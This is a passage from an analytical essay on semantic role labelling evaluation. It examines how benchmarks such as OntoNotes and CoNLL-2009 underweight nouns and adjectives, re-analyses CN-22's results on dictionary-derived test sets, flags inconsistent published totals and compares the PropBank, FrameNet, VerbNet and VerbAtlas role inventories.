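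CoNLL-2009 offers a partial comparison because nouns have far more weight there. In Marcheggiani and colleagues' breakdown, 61% of its arguments belong to verbs, leaving about 39% for nouns. A two-point gain on nouns therefore adds about 0.8 points to the overall argument score, compared with 0.14 at a weight of 7%. Roth and Lapata, who used this benchmark, were motivated partly by the problem of nominal predicates and trained separate networks for nouns and verbs. Their system, PathLSTM, found 3.3 percentage points more of the nouns' ARG0 arguments and 2.2 points more of their ARG1 arguments than an older system called mate-tools. The gains for verbs were smaller (1.8 and 1.1). One paper can't show that the benchmark caused the interest in nouns, but it does show that work on nouns could improve results there.

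Even when a benchmark includes nouns, researchers may report results only for verbs. Conia and Navigli used CoNLL-2009 when they introduced CN-22, and found that language models represent noun and verb predicates differently, but they gave their final results for verbs only. Their changes raised F1 from 91.8 to 92.2 with a smaller version of BERT and from 91.7 to 92.8 with a larger one, but we can't tell from these scores whether the changes also help with nouns.

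### Too little weight, no weight and too few examples

A skewed test set can have three different faults, which need different remedies.

Nouns in OntoNotes have too little weight in the pooled score. This is the easiest fault to correct, because the test set contains many nouns and researchers can calculate a separate noun score from existing output. Pooling creates the same problem in other fields. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example of a system that finds only half of the 20 cases in the smallest of three classes but has a pooled F1 of 80 across all 100 cases. Some newer benchmarks fix the weights in advance. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests how well programs extract the contents of documents, averages each group of pages separately, so adding pages to a group does not increase that group's influence.

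CoNLL-2012 doesn't test adjectives, and CoNLL-2005 doesn't test nouns. These groups have zero weight in the overall score, so their scores can't be calculated from the test results and can only be measured with new annotated examples. The overall score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the groups in the test, but a missing group's score can fall outside that range. The version of CN-22 trained on both verbs and nouns scores at least 76 for roles on each predicate type that OntoNotes tests properly, but when Orlando and colleagues tried it on the adjectives in PB-Examples, it scored 25.6.

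The revised OntoNotes test set has too few adjectives to measure how well a system performs on them. They cover only three rolesets, so a separate adjective score would mainly reflect how the system handles those three senses. Giving adjectives more weight would worsen the problem, because a large part of the overall score could then depend on a handful of sentences.

Harbecke and colleagues found this problem in SemEval, another relation classification benchmark. One system had the higher pooled score, 89.1 against 88.4, but the other led by 87.8 to 82.7 when all 18 relations had equal weight. One of those relations occurs only once in the test set. Getting that sentence right or wrong changes the equally weighted score by up to 5.6 points, which is more than the 5.1-point gap between the two systems.

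## What happens when a system meets predicates that the benchmark left out?

Giving adjectives more weight does not help when a test set has hardly any. To test how CN-22 handles the predicates missing from OntoNotes, Orlando and colleagues took labelled sentences for thousands of further senses from PropBank's own inventory.

### Test sets made from a dictionary

PropBank keeps its inventory in frame files, which list rolesets, their roles and labelled example sentences to guide annotators. PropBank's *Predicate* page for "cordon", for instance, has the example "The police cordoned off the crime scene from the rest of the park". The police are ARG0, the crime scene is ARG1 and "from the rest of the park" is ARG2. The example is headed "All arguments" because the sentence fills every role in cordon.01.

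The editors wrote these examples for human readers, and a program could not always interpret them. The examples gave an argument's words but not its position, so if a word occurred twice in the sentence, it was unclear which occurrence was the argument. Many examples also contained symbols for unspoken subjects. Pradhan and colleagues report that, for release 3.4, the editors added exact positions and either replaced each symbol with the words it stood for or removed the argument.

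Orlando and colleagues made PB-Examples from the examples in PropBank 3, then made the harder PB-Unseen by keeping only the senses missing from OntoNotes. They ran the same three versions of CN-22 on both sets without further training.

CN-22 was almost certainly given the predicates. The version trained only on verbs has an F1 of 83.5 for noun senses in OntoNotes, and it could hardly have scored so high if it also had to work out which nouns were predicates. The experiment therefore skips identifying predicates, the first of the four steps in SRL. A verb-only system would probably score lower on raw text than it does in the results below.

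### Role scores

The table gives F1 for labelling arguments.

| Test set | Predicates tested | Trained on verbs only | Trained on nouns only | Trained on verbs and nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB-Examples | verbs | 57.8 | 15.1 | 59.7 |
| PB-Examples | nouns | 34.6 | 45.1 | 59.1 |
| PB-Examples | adjectives | 25.1 | 5.4 | 25.6 |
| PB-Examples | all | 49.6 | 22.1 | 55.2 |
| PB-Unseen | verbs | 25.6 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
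| PB-Unseen | nouns | 6.8 | 29.1 | 17.8 |
| PB-Unseen | adjectives | 16.5 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| PB-Unseen | all | 26.1 | 16.3 | 28.5 |

The version trained on both verbs and nouns scored 84.1 overall on OntoNotes. On PB-Examples it scores 55.2, and on PB-Unseen 28.5.

Adding noun data to the verb data raises the noun score on PB-Examples by 24.5 points, from 34.6 to 59.1, which is nearly equal to the verb score. Adjectives gain only 0.5 points on PB-Examples and 0.2 on PB-Unseen. Orlando and colleagues conclude that learning two predicate types together does not greatly improve performance on a third. They argue that CN-22 had seemed able to handle different predicate types only because the OntoNotes test set has almost no adjectives.

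Even on PB-Examples, the overall score is a poor guide to performance on adjectives. Because the combined version's verb and noun scores are so close, its total of 55.2 implies that adjectives have a weight of about 13%. They lower the total by about four points, but it is still more than twice the adjective score.

### Rare senses and unfamiliar word classes

Word class is only part of the problem. CN-22 was trained on hundreds of thousands of verb occurrences, yet the combined version's F1 on verbs falls from 84.7 on OntoNotes to 59.7 on PB-Examples and 28.9 on PB-Unseen. Since these predicates are all verbs, the drop must come from the unfamiliar senses, the style of the dictionary sentences, or both.

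The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. PB-Examples mixes senses that occur in OntoNotes with senses that do not. Suppose that CN-22 chooses the familiar senses as accurately in dictionary sentences as it does in OntoNotes, with a score of 95.4. Its sense score is 80.7 on all the verbs in PB-Examples and 51.1 on the unseen ones. If *u* is the share of verb examples with an unseen sense, then

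95.4 × (1 − *u*) + 51.1 × *u* = 80.7, so *u* = 14.7 ÷ 44.3 = 33%

The scores of the verbs-only version give a similar figure, 34%. Unseen senses make up a larger share of the verb rolesets (45%) than of the verb examples, presumably because common verbs have more examples each.

The same equation applies to role scores. If a third of the verb arguments belong to unseen senses, on which CN-22 scores 28.9, it must score about 75 on the rest to reach 59.7 overall. So about 10 of the 25 points it loses between OntoNotes and PB-Examples come from familiar senses in unfamiliar sentences, and about 15 from unseen senses.

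| Predicate type | OntoNotes | PB-Examples, familiar senses (estimate) | PB-Examples, all | PB-Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 84.7 | 75 | 59.7 | 28.9 |
| Nouns | 76.1 | 76 | 59.1 | 17.8 |
| Adjectives | – | 40 to 60 | 25.6 | 16.7 |

For nouns, nearly the whole drop on PB-Examples seems to come from unseen senses. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed sense accuracy. If CN-22 chose only 90% of the familiar verb senses correctly, its role score on them would be about 69, and if it chose them all correctly, the score would be about 80. The calculation also assumes that familiar and unseen predicates have about the same number of arguments.

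The adjective score is given as a range, 40 to 60, because OntoNotes provides no adjective score to start from. The two ends correspond to sense accuracies of 75% and 100% on familiar adjective senses. A sense is familiar if its roleset occurs in OntoNotes with some predicate, usually a verb or noun. For example, fear.01 might occur with "fear" but not with "afraid".

Much of the adjectives' low score on PB-Examples is therefore due to rare senses. An adjective roleset in PB-Examples is about twice as likely as a verb roleset to be missing from OntoNotes, so comparing adjectives with verbs on that test set also means comparing rare senses with more common ones. On PB-Unseen, where every sense is new, the gap between verbs and adjectives shrinks from 34 points to 12, and adjectives score only a point below nouns. Word class still matters, though, since even at the top of the estimated range,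 CN-22 scores about 15 points lower on familiar adjective senses than on familiar verb senses.

Orlando and colleagues give two likely causes for the poor transfer between predicate types. One is that PropBank does not link related rolesets such as theft.01 and steal.01, and the other is that recent systems may be bad at recognising patterns that the types share. The estimates fit the first explanation fairly well, since CN-22 seems to do much better on adjectives that share a roleset with a verb or noun in the training data than on adjectives with a roleset of their own. The second cause may also contribute, because CN-22 still does worse on adjectives with a shared roleset than on verbs.

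### Why does training on nouns help with unseen verbs?

The sense scores contain a result that Orlando and colleagues do not discuss.

| Test set | Predicates tested | Trained on verbs only | Trained on nouns only | Trained on verbs and nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB-Examples | verbs | 79.1 | 65.6 | 80.7 |
| PB-Examples | nouns | 70.7 | 75.4 | 80.0 |
| PB-Examples | adjectives | 54.0 | 59.5 | 56.4 |
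| PB-Examples | all | 74.7 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| PB-Unseen | verbs | 46.8 | 62.0 | 51.1 |
| PB-Unseen | nouns | 34.3 | 60.3 | 38.5 |
| PB-Unseen | adjectives | 42.8 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| PB-Unseen | all | 51.4 | 64.1 | 53.6 |

On the verbs in PB-Unseen, the version trained only on nouns has a sense score of 62.0, while the version trained only on verbs has 46.8. Nouns-only training also gives the best results for unseen nouns and adjectives. But the role scores suggest that nouns don't teach a system more about verbs than verbs do. On the same unseen verbs, the nouns-only version scores 15.4 for roles, ten points below the verbs-only version.

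A system can choose a sense that it never met in training because PropBank numbers the senses of each word and lists which ones exist. A system that consults the list cannot go wrong if a word has only one sense, and if it has several, the first is usually a good guess. The system in *Greedy, Joint Syntactic-Semantic Parsing with Stack LSTMs* (Swayamdipta, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) chooses sense 01 when it meets a predicate that was not in its training data. That sense was correct for 91.22% of the distinct predicates in the English training data of CoNLL-2009. Conia and Navigli found that a simple classifier chose the right sense for 84.8% of verbs in CoNLL-2009, even though its input came from a language model with random weights. They attribute this to most predicates in the benchmark having their first sense.

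CN-22 may do the same when it has learned nothing useful about a word. One piece of evidence is that the nouns-only version's verb score changes little between the two dictionary test sets, from 65.6 on all the verbs in PB-Examples to 62.0 on the unseen ones. A guess should be about as good for verbs that occur in OntoNotes as for verbs that don't, if the system was trained on neither. By contrast, the verbs-only version drops from 79.1 to 46.8.

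A score of 62, though far below 91, is also roughly what one might expect from always choosing sense 01. The CoNLL-2009 figure comes from newspaper text, where later senses are rare. A dictionary illustrates every sense, so a word with four senses contributes one example of sense 01 and at least three of the others. Removing the senses found in OntoNotes probably removes more first senses than later ones.

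But the default does not explain why the verbs-only version does worse, since that version could fall back on sense 01 too. A likelier reason is that PB-Unseen excludes every sense in OntoNotes. If the training data had contained break.01 but not break.02, PB-Unseen would test only break.02, and a system that had learned to associate "broke" with break.01 would get it wrong. Any sense that CN-22 learned from OntoNotes is a wrong answer on PB-Unseen. Training on verbs teaches CN-22 many more senses than training on nouns does, so it has many more wrong answers to choose from. Because nouns and verbs often share rolesets, this would also explain why adding verb data lowers the sense score for unseen nouns from 60.3 to 38.5.

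This explanation also has problems. Always choosing sense 01 would be wrong in the break.02 example too. The nouns-only version can gain an advantage only if it sometimes picks a later sense, or if OntoNotes often contains a later sense of a verb but not the first. The combined version has learned the most senses, so under this explanation it should do worst on PB-Unseen, but it scores 2 to 4 points higher than the verbs-only version on every predicate type. The nouns-only version also scores only 47.6 on the verbs in OntoNotes itself. Judging by CoNLL-2009, always choosing sense 01 should score higher, although OntoNotes has more conversation and labels auxiliary verbs, which may make first senses less common.

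The first-sense default is therefore a plausible explanation for the nouns-only version's score of 62, but it does not explain the 15-point lead over the verbs-only version. Testing this explanation would require knowing the share of PB-Unseen verbs whose correct label is sense 01 and how often each version of CN-22 chooses 01. Orlando and colleagues report neither figure. If sense 01 is correct for close to 62% of the verbs, always choosing it would beat the verbs-only version by about 15 points without any training.

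### Totals that do not add up

Four of the six totals for PB-Unseen are higher than the best group score, which is impossible for pooled F1 if the groups make up the whole test set. The three sense totals are 51.4, 64.1 and 53.6, while the best group scores are 46.8, 62.0 and 51.1, respectively. The role total of the verbs-only version is 26.1, while the best group score is 25.6.

The totals for PB-Examples all lie within the bounds, but one is suspicious. If CN-22 gives one sense for each predicate, each predicate has the same weight in all three sense totals. The totals for the verbs-only and combined versions imply that the test set is about 73% verbs, 14% nouns and 13% adjectives. With that mix, the nouns-only version should total about 66, but the published figure is 69.7. Nouns would need at least 42% of the weight to reach 69.7, which the other two totals rule out.

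One explanation is that the totals include predicates that are not verbs, nouns or adjectives. PropBank has several other kinds, and Pradhan and colleagues list light verb constructions such as "take a walk", multi-word expressions, prepositions, adverbs and prefixes. The data that Orlando and colleagues released are consistent with this explanation, because each test set has separate files for verbs, nouns and adjectives, plus a fourth called "all". It is unclear from the documentation whether the fourth file contains anything that the other three lack.

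Such a group would have to be fairly large and very easy. To raise the verbs-only version's sense total to 51.4, it would need at least 8.6% of the weight, even if CN-22 got every one of its senses right and all the other predicates were verbs. With a more realistic mix of verbs, nouns and adjectives, based on their roleset counts, it would need about 13%. Near-perfect scores are possible for fixed expressions. "Jump the shark", which PropBank treats as a single predicate, presumably has only one sense, so a system that has located the expression can't choose the wrong one.

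The paper's table counts against this explanation, since it labels the totals as covering verbs, nouns and adjectives. If that label is accurate, either some of the published numbers are wrong or the researchers calculated the totals differently from the group scores. Counting the predicates in the four files would show which.

The PB-Unseen totals are best ignored for now. The group scores, which the estimates above use, do not contradict one another, but an error in the totals makes errors elsewhere in the table more likely. The main findings do not depend on small differences. The combined version's PB-Unseen score would have to be wrong by more than 50 points for that version to do as well on unseen verbs as on those in OntoNotes.

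### Are dictionary examples a fair test?

Dictionary examples are chosen to illustrate usage, so they are not a sample of ordinary text. *Guidelines for Propbank framers* (Babko-Malaya, 2005) told the people who wrote the frame files to start with sentences from the corpus and select ones that illustrate every role and construction. The examples for "open" include a news sentence about Texas Instruments opening a plant in South Korea, but also "This can opener opens bottles, too!", in which the subject is an instrument.

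This way of choosing sentences could make the test harder, because instruments, beneficiaries and other less common roles appear more often than in a newspaper, and their higher-numbered labels change meaning from one roleset to the next. It could also make the test easier, because the examples tend to state the arguments in full. That may be why the verbs-only version scores 34.6 for the roles of nouns in PB-Examples but only 16.4 in OntoNotes, where writers leave many of a noun's participants implicit.

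Some of the sentences may have been in CN-22's training data. The early frame files took examples from the Wall Street Journal corpus, and OntoNotes includes part of the same text. Any overlap would raise the scores on familiar senses in PB-Examples. It should matter much less for PB-Unseen, because CN-22 would have been trained on the sentence without a label for the predicate being tested.

A more basic limitation is that a dictionary gives rare senses far more weight than they have in use. Suppose that 5% of the verb arguments in a collection of documents belonged to senses missing from OntoNotes. With the combined version's scores of 84.7 and 28.9, its F1 on verbs would be about 82, about three points below the benchmark figure. PB-Unseen shows how badly a system does in cases that are rare in everyday news, so it does not predict how well the system will do on such news. A user with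 legal or medical documents may meet those cases often.

### One system and no training on adjectives

Orlando and colleagues tested a single system, which two of them had built. They reported one score for each version and did not show how much scores would vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Other architectures might transfer better between predicate types.

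The earlier work by Conia and Navigli offers some support from a simpler set-up. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict which roles accompany a predicate, using only the numbers that a language model produces for that word. With the language model BERT, a probe trained and tested on verbs had an F1 of 85.7, and one trained and tested on nouns had 77.5. The verb probe scored 63.3 on nouns, below the 68.5 of a control probe trained on nouns with input from a model with random weights. The noun probe scored 67.5 on verbs, also below the control's 72.0. Results were similar with a second language model, RoBERTa.

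The control had an advantage because it could learn which roles are most common with the predicate type it was tested on, so its higher score doesn't prove that nothing transfers. The results suggest that the difficulty is not specific to CN-22's upper layers, because the probes didn't include those layers. However, the results come from the same research group and from CoNLL-2009, in which nouns and verbs have separate inventories.

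The adjective scores are open to a further objection, because CN-22 had no adjectives to learn from. Before it was trained on nouns, it scored 34.6 on the nouns in PB-Examples, not far above its 25.6 on adjectives. Noun data then raised the noun score to 59.1, and adjective data might do as much for adjectives. Orlando and colleagues write that they could not try this because, to their knowledge, no PropBank training set included adjectives. That is nearly true of OntoNotes, but the English Web Treebank and BOLT have over 14,000 labelled adjectives between them, and O'Gorman and colleagues had published counts of PropBank's adjectives in 2018. The score of 25.6 measures how well CN-22 can apply what it learned about verbs and nouns to adjectives, not how well it would do after training on adjectives.

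## Does the choice of role inventory change the result?

Because PropBank doesn't link related rolesets such as steal.01 and theft.01, Orlando and colleagues tested whether CN-22 would generalise better with a different inventory. They compared PropBank with FrameNet, VerbNet and VerbAtlas, which group predicates with similar meanings or grammar.

### How the inventories treat "eat" and "steal"

PropBank lists senses one word at a time, so "ate" in "Joe ate his lunch" is labeled eat.01, with Joe as ARG0 and the lunch as ARG1. "Devour" has its own roleset. NomBank works the same way but covers only nouns.

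FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe. "Eat", "feed" and "devour" all belong to the Ingestion frame. In "Joe ate the lunch", Joe is the Ingestor and the lunch is the Ingestibles. Most roles exist only in their own frame. For example, the Impact frame has an Impactor and an Impactee. *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) explains that verbs, nouns and adjectives can all belong to the same frame.

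VerbNet groups verbs by the sentence patterns they can occur in, and all its classes draw on one list of roles, such as Agent and Patient. VerbAtlas combines groups like FrameNet's with roles like VerbNet's. Di Fabio, Conia and Navigli (2019) built it by sorting the 13,767 verb synsets (sets of synonyms) in WordNet, a lexical database, into 466 frames by hand. The frames share 25 roles. The EAT frame, for example, includes "devour".

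| Inventory | Sense of "ate" | Joe / his lunch | Do predicates share roles? | "Steal" and "theft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | eat.01 | ARG0 / ARG1 | same labels, but each roleset defines them | separate rolesets, no link |
| NomBank | none | – | as in PropBank | has only "theft" |
| FrameNet | Ingestion | Ingestor / Ingestibles | mostly only within a frame | same frame |
| VerbNet | Eat-39.1-1 | Agent / Patient | yes | has only "steal" |
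| VerbAtlas | EAT | Agent / Patient | yes | originally only "steal" |

VerbAtlas had no nouns or adjectives, so Orlando and colleagues added 5,334 noun senses and 2,968 adjective senses by following WordNet's links between related words. WordNet treats "theft" and "stealing" as synonyms and links "stealing" to "steal", so this method should put "theft" and "steal" in the same frame. NounAtlas later extended the idea to about 10,000 noun senses.

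The inventories also differ greatly in size. Conia, Barba and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Role Labeling Meets Definition Modeling*, count over 2,000 different roles in FrameNet, compared with 50 to 60 in the PropBank-style data of CoNLL-2009 and CoNLL-2012. With more roles, a system has fewer examples of each to learn from. PropBank avoids this sparsity by reusing a few labels for different kinds of participant. Di Fabio and colleagues point out that the person who eats and the person who feels are both ARG0 in PropBank, although VerbAtlas would call the first an Agent and the second an Experiencer.

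### Why CoNLL-2009 cannot settle the question

CoNLL-2009 takes its verb labels from PropBank and its noun labels from NomBank. A lower score on nouns may therefore mean that nouns are harder to analyse, or only that NomBank's labels are harder to predict. The two scores also partly measure different tasks, because NomBank's choice of nouns is broader.

PropBank and NomBank share only 861 of the 8,815 distinct rolesets that Navigli and colleagues count. A system trained on CoNLL-2009's verbs would do badly on its noun senses even if it modelled the nouns' meanings perfectly, because most of the noun labels would be absent from its training data.

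OntoNotes uses PropBank for both verbs and nouns, so a change of inventory can't explain why the verbs-only CN-22 did so badly on nouns there.

### What PropBank's merger did for rare senses

PropBank used to have the same division internally, with separate rolesets for a verb and for the noun or adjective related to it. O'Gorman and colleagues describe how the editors merged them. They first decided which words belonged together, such as "insert" and "insertion". A program then matched rolesets whose definitions agreed, and experienced editors checked the rest by hand. The merger cut the number of rolesets by 24%, from 13,460 to 10,183. Most existing annotations could be converted automatically, but people had to relabel about 12,000 occurrences, roughly 2% of the total, because the old label could correspond to more than one new label.

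The seven rolesets of "appeal" were merged into three, one for each meaning. The rare noun senses now share a roleset with the more common verb senses, so a system can learn from the verb what ARG0 and ARG1 mean for the noun. The system still has few examples of where the noun's arguments appear in a sentence, and it can't learn from "The company appealed the ruling" how to find the company in "the company's appeal".

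O'Gorman and colleagues checked the merger's effect on LORELEI, the mostly newswire corpus, by counting how many of its predicates had too few examples in PropBank's other corpora. The merger reduced that number whichever threshold they chose. They did not show that it improved accuracy. Their system scored an F1 of 79.0 on the CoNLL-2012 test set and 78.3 on the merged OntoNotes, but the two scores aren't comparable because the merged version also has many more annotated nouns.

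The merger is based on word forms, so it left "steal" and "theft" separate. The merger can't account for CN-22's failures on unfamiliar predicates, because PB-Examples comes from PropBank 3, which already has the merged rolesets.

### Four sets of labels on the same sentences

To compare inventories directly, Orlando and colleagues built Parallel-SemLink, a dataset of OntoNotes sentences that have PropBank, FrameNet and VerbNet labels. It is based on SemLink, which links those three inventories. They added VerbAtlas labels by converting the VerbNet ones. The dataset has 7,336 sentences for training, 816 for tuning and 906 for testing. They trained a separate version of CN-22 on each inventory and tested it on that same inventory.

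| Labels | F1 for senses | F1 for roles |
|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 97.9 | 88.1 |
| FrameNet | 97.9 | 89.4 |
| VerbNet | 98.6 | 89.5 |
| VerbAtlas | 98.7 | 89.7 |

VerbAtlas scores best, with 13% fewer role errors and 38% fewer sense errors than PropBank. Orlando and colleagues conclude that grouping predicates with similar meanings, and using roles that mean the same thing for every predicate, can help a system generalise to unseen patterns.

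The role scores don't fit the second part of that explanation well. FrameNet's roles are the least shared, yet it scores 1.3 points above PropBank and only 0.3 below VerbAtlas. FrameNet, VerbNet and VerbAtlas all group different verbs together, while PropBank does not, so the grouping may matter more than the shared roles. Gung and Palmer (2021) offer some support for this in *Predicate Representations and Polysemy in VerbNet Semantic Parsing*, where they found that a system labelling a rare verb can benefit from the training examples of other verbs in its VerbNet class.

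The differences are also small for a test of this size. Zapirain, Agirre and Màrquez (2008), in *Robustness and Generalization of Role Sets*, calculated a margin of error of ±0.9 points for a similar comparison with 7,744 arguments. Parallel-SemLink's 906 test sentences probably contain far fewer arguments, so the margin should be wider. Testing on the same sentences makes a comparison more precise, but the 0.3-point difference between FrameNet and VerbAtlas could easily be due to chance.

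Parallel-SemLink has only verbs, and its test sentences come from the same source as its training sentences, so results on it give little evidence about unseen senses and none about nouns or adjectives. It also leaves out verbs that are hard to translate from one inventory to another. Zapirain and colleagues could fully convert only 56% of the annotated verbs in CoNLL-2005 from PropBank to VerbNet. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that matching the inventories one to one loses information.

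### Equal numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives

Orlando and colleagues then built Challenge-SRL, a challenge set for all three predicate types. They picked 96 sentences at random for each type from PB-Unseen, the dictionary examples of senses missing from OntoNotes. Three experts independently labelled the 288 sentences with both PropBank and VerbAtlas. They disagreed on 32% of the annotations at first, and on 6% after discussion.

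Challenge-SRL has 1,898 predicate-argument pairs, or 6.6 per sentence. By Conia, Barba and colleagues' counts, CoNLL-2012 has about 2.3 arguments per predicate. The higher figure for Challenge-SRL may come from counting PropBank and VerbAtlas labels separately, or from including several predicates in each sentence.

| Task | Labels | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | PropBank | 14.5 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
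| Senses | VerbAtlas | 49.4 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 26.0 |
| Roles | PropBank | 5.5 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 54.2 |
| Roles | VerbAtlas | 47.0 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 42.8 |

The PropBank role total of 54.2 must be wrong, because a pooled F1 can't be higher than every group score. It is also higher than VerbAtlas's 42.8, which would reverse the finding. A misplaced decimal point is a likely cause, because 5.42 would fit the group scores.

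VerbAtlas has much higher group scores for roles. For senses, it scores higher on verbs but lower on nouns and adjectives. Orlando and colleagues attribute the lower noun and adjective scores to the lack of a dictionary that lists the possible frames of each noun and adjective. CN-22 can choose a verb's frame from the few listed for that verb, but it has to choose a noun's frame from hundreds.

With VerbAtlas, CN-22 picks the right frame for fewer than one noun in five but still scores 44.2 on noun roles. A practical advantage of roles shared across frames is that a correct Agent label still means the person did something, even if the frame is wrong. A PropBank ARG2 can mean something quite different if the sense is wrong.

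The comparison favours VerbAtlas in one respect. The sentences count as unseen because their PropBank rolesets do not occur in OntoNotes. VerbAtlas has only 466 frames, so many of the same predicates will belong to a frame that appeared with other verbs in CN-22's training data. Frames are meant to let a model reuse examples across verbs, but this means that CN-22 has to produce unfamiliar sense labels for PropBank and often familiar ones for VerbAtlas. A correct frame is also less informative than a correct roleset, since EAT covers both nibbling and devouring.

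### The PropBank scores are suspiciously low

Challenge-SRL is a random sample of PB-Unseen, so CN-22 should get similar PropBank scores on both. It does not.

| PropBank labels | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses, PB-Unseen | 51.1 | 38.5 | 45.1 |
| Senses, Challenge-SRL | 14.5 | 22.2 | 27.7 |
| Roles, PB-Unseen | 28.9 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Roles, Challenge-SRL | 5.5 | 2.1 | 10.8 |

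The PB-Unseen scores come from the version trained on both verbs and nouns. With 96 verbs, chance could plausibly move a sense score of 51 by about 10 points in either direction, but not by 37. Orlando and colleagues do not explain the difference. The new annotations may differ from PropBank's own, or the PropBank version of CN-22 may have had different training data. The amount of data matters a great deal here, since the VerbAtlas version scores 49.4 on verb senses when trained on OntoNotes but only 6.2 when trained on the much smaller Parallel-SemLink.

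If the PB-Unseen scores better reflect how well CN-22 performs with PropBank, VerbAtlas's lead on verb senses disappears (49.4 against 51.1). Its lead on roles shrinks but remains large, at about 18 points for verbs, 26 for nouns and 20 for adjectives. This comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different annotations, but it makes the role result more credible than the sense result.

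### Borrowing from word sense disambiguation

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing the right dictionary sense for any content word, predicate or not. WSD research has paid more attention to nouns and adjectives than SRL research has. Orlando and colleagues ran an existing WSD system, AMuSE-WSD, on Challenge-SRL without further training. The system assigns each word to a WordNet synset, which they converted to the matching VerbAtlas frame.

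They also calculated the score of an oracle that always picks the better of the WSD system's answer and CN-22's. An oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answer in advance, but its score shows how much could be gained by combining two systems that make different mistakes.

| System | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-22, trained on Parallel-SemLink | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
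| CN-22, trained on OntoNotes | 49.4 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 26.0 |
| AMuSE-WSD | 46.7 | 32.7 | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Oracle, Parallel-SemLink version and WSD | 58.9 | 37.2 | 9.3 | 31.4 |
| Oracle, OntoNotes version and WSD | 60.5 | 41.6 | 25.6 | 41.5 |

The WSD system does nearly as well as CN-22 on verbs and much better on nouns, and its total is 5.7 points higher, probably because it learned from nouns as well as verbs. Its adjective score is very low, perhaps because many adjectives have no frame, or the wrong one, in the extended VerbAtlas. Orlando and colleagues write that the WSD system beats the Parallel-SemLink version on every predicate type, but the 0.7-point difference for adjectives amounts to less than one of the 96 sentences.

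Several numbers in these results conflict. CN-22's scores for noun and adjective senses are 5.2 and 10.2 here but 17.7 and 13.5 in the main results, although the verb score and the total are the same in both. The main results are more likely to be right, because the three predicate types have equal numbers of sentences and the three scores there average close to the total of 26.0. The oracle with the Parallel-SemLink version has a total of 31.4, below the 31.7 of the WSD system alone, but an oracle can't do worse than either of its parts.

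The adjective score of 25.6 for the other oracle is also doubtful. If both systems answer every time, the oracle's accuracy can't exceed the sum of theirs, which is 14.0%, or 17.3% with the higher CN-22 figure. The WSD system's advantage on nouns is more reliable, since it holds with either CN-22 score. The 15.5-point gain from the oracle, from 26.0 to 41.5, suggests that the two systems get different predicates right, but its exact size is uncertain.

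### Do shared roles help with unseen verbs?

Zapirain and colleagues had tested the same idea in 2008 and found the opposite. Using the CoNLL-2005 verbs that they could convert completely to VerbNet, they trained one system on PropBank's roles and another on VerbNet's. In one experiment they trained the systems on 40 verbs, such as "build" and "explain", and tested them on 10 others, such as "buy" and "kill".

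| Condition | F1, PropBank roles | F1, VerbNet roles |
|---|---|---|
| System knows the verb's sense | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| System does not know the sense | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| System has no information about the verb | 73.5 | 61.8 |
| Verbs not in the training data | 73.3 | 57.8 |

The last row comes from smaller training and test sets and has a margin of about four points either way, but the gap is over 15 points. Zapirain and colleagues explain that a system can often find ARG0 and ARG1 from grammar alone. It needs information about the verb's meaning to choose between an Agent and an Experiencer, or between a Theme and a Topic. When they removed all information about the verb, the score for ARG1 fell from 79.8 to 73.3, while the score for Patient fell from 78.6 to 25.1.

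PropBank's two most common labels are also more consistent than its verb-by-verb definitions suggest. Zapirain and colleagues cite an earlier count in which ARG0 corresponded to VerbNet's Agent 85% of the time. ARG1 was more mixed, corresponding to Theme 47% of the time and Topic 23%. They also tested whether VerbNet did worse simply because it has more roles. Combining its 23 roles into 7 groups raised F1 from 77.0 to 78.1, but predicting PropBank roles and converting them to the same groups did just as well (78.2).

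These systems predate language models such as BERT, and they treated a verb missing from their training data almost as an unknown word. A modern system starts from a language model trained on unlabelled text that contains "devour" many times, so it may be able to infer that "devour" takes the same roles as "eat". That would make shared roles more useful than they were in 2008.

More recent results fit this explanation. *Learning Semantic Role Labeling from Compatible Label Sequences* (Li, Kazeminejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on the language model RoBERTa that predicts PropBank and VerbNet roles together. The basic version had a higher F1 on VerbNet roles than on PropBank roles, both on the *Wall Street Journal* test (90.7 against 89.1) and on the Brown fiction test (84.4 against 82.5). However, the system received the correct verb senses as input, so it didn't have to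 work out what kind of verb each one was.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of errors in that information by replacing some of the correct VerbNet classes, and separately some of the PropBank senses, with random ones.

| Share of wrong classes or senses | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for VerbNet roles, wrong classes | 91.2 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 79.0 |
| F1 for PropBank roles, wrong senses | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 83.1 |

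VerbNet's lead disappears when somewhere between 5% and 10% of the classes are wrong. This system rules out any role that the assigned class does not allow, so a wrong class does more harm than it would in a system without that rule. CN-22's VerbAtlas results suggest the effect isn't universal, since its role score for nouns is fairly high even though most of its frames are wrong.

For verbs whose roles can be converted between PropBank and VerbNet, the two inventories contain nearly the same information. Given the correct PropBank roles and senses and the VerbNet class, Li and colleagues' system recovered the VerbNet roles with an F1 above 99. A difference between PropBank and VerbNet scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one system interprets the sentences better.

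A fairer comparison scores both systems with the same labels. Di Fabio and colleagues did this for verbs in CoNLL-2009 by converting predicted VerbAtlas roles to PropBank roles. A system trained only on VerbAtlas labels then scored 90.9 and one trained only on PropBank and NomBank labels scored 90.5, so the choice of inventory made a difference of 0.4 points on ordinary newspaper text. A system trained on both scored 91.1. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for unseen nouns and adjectives, where the Challenge-SRL results suggest the difference could be much larger.

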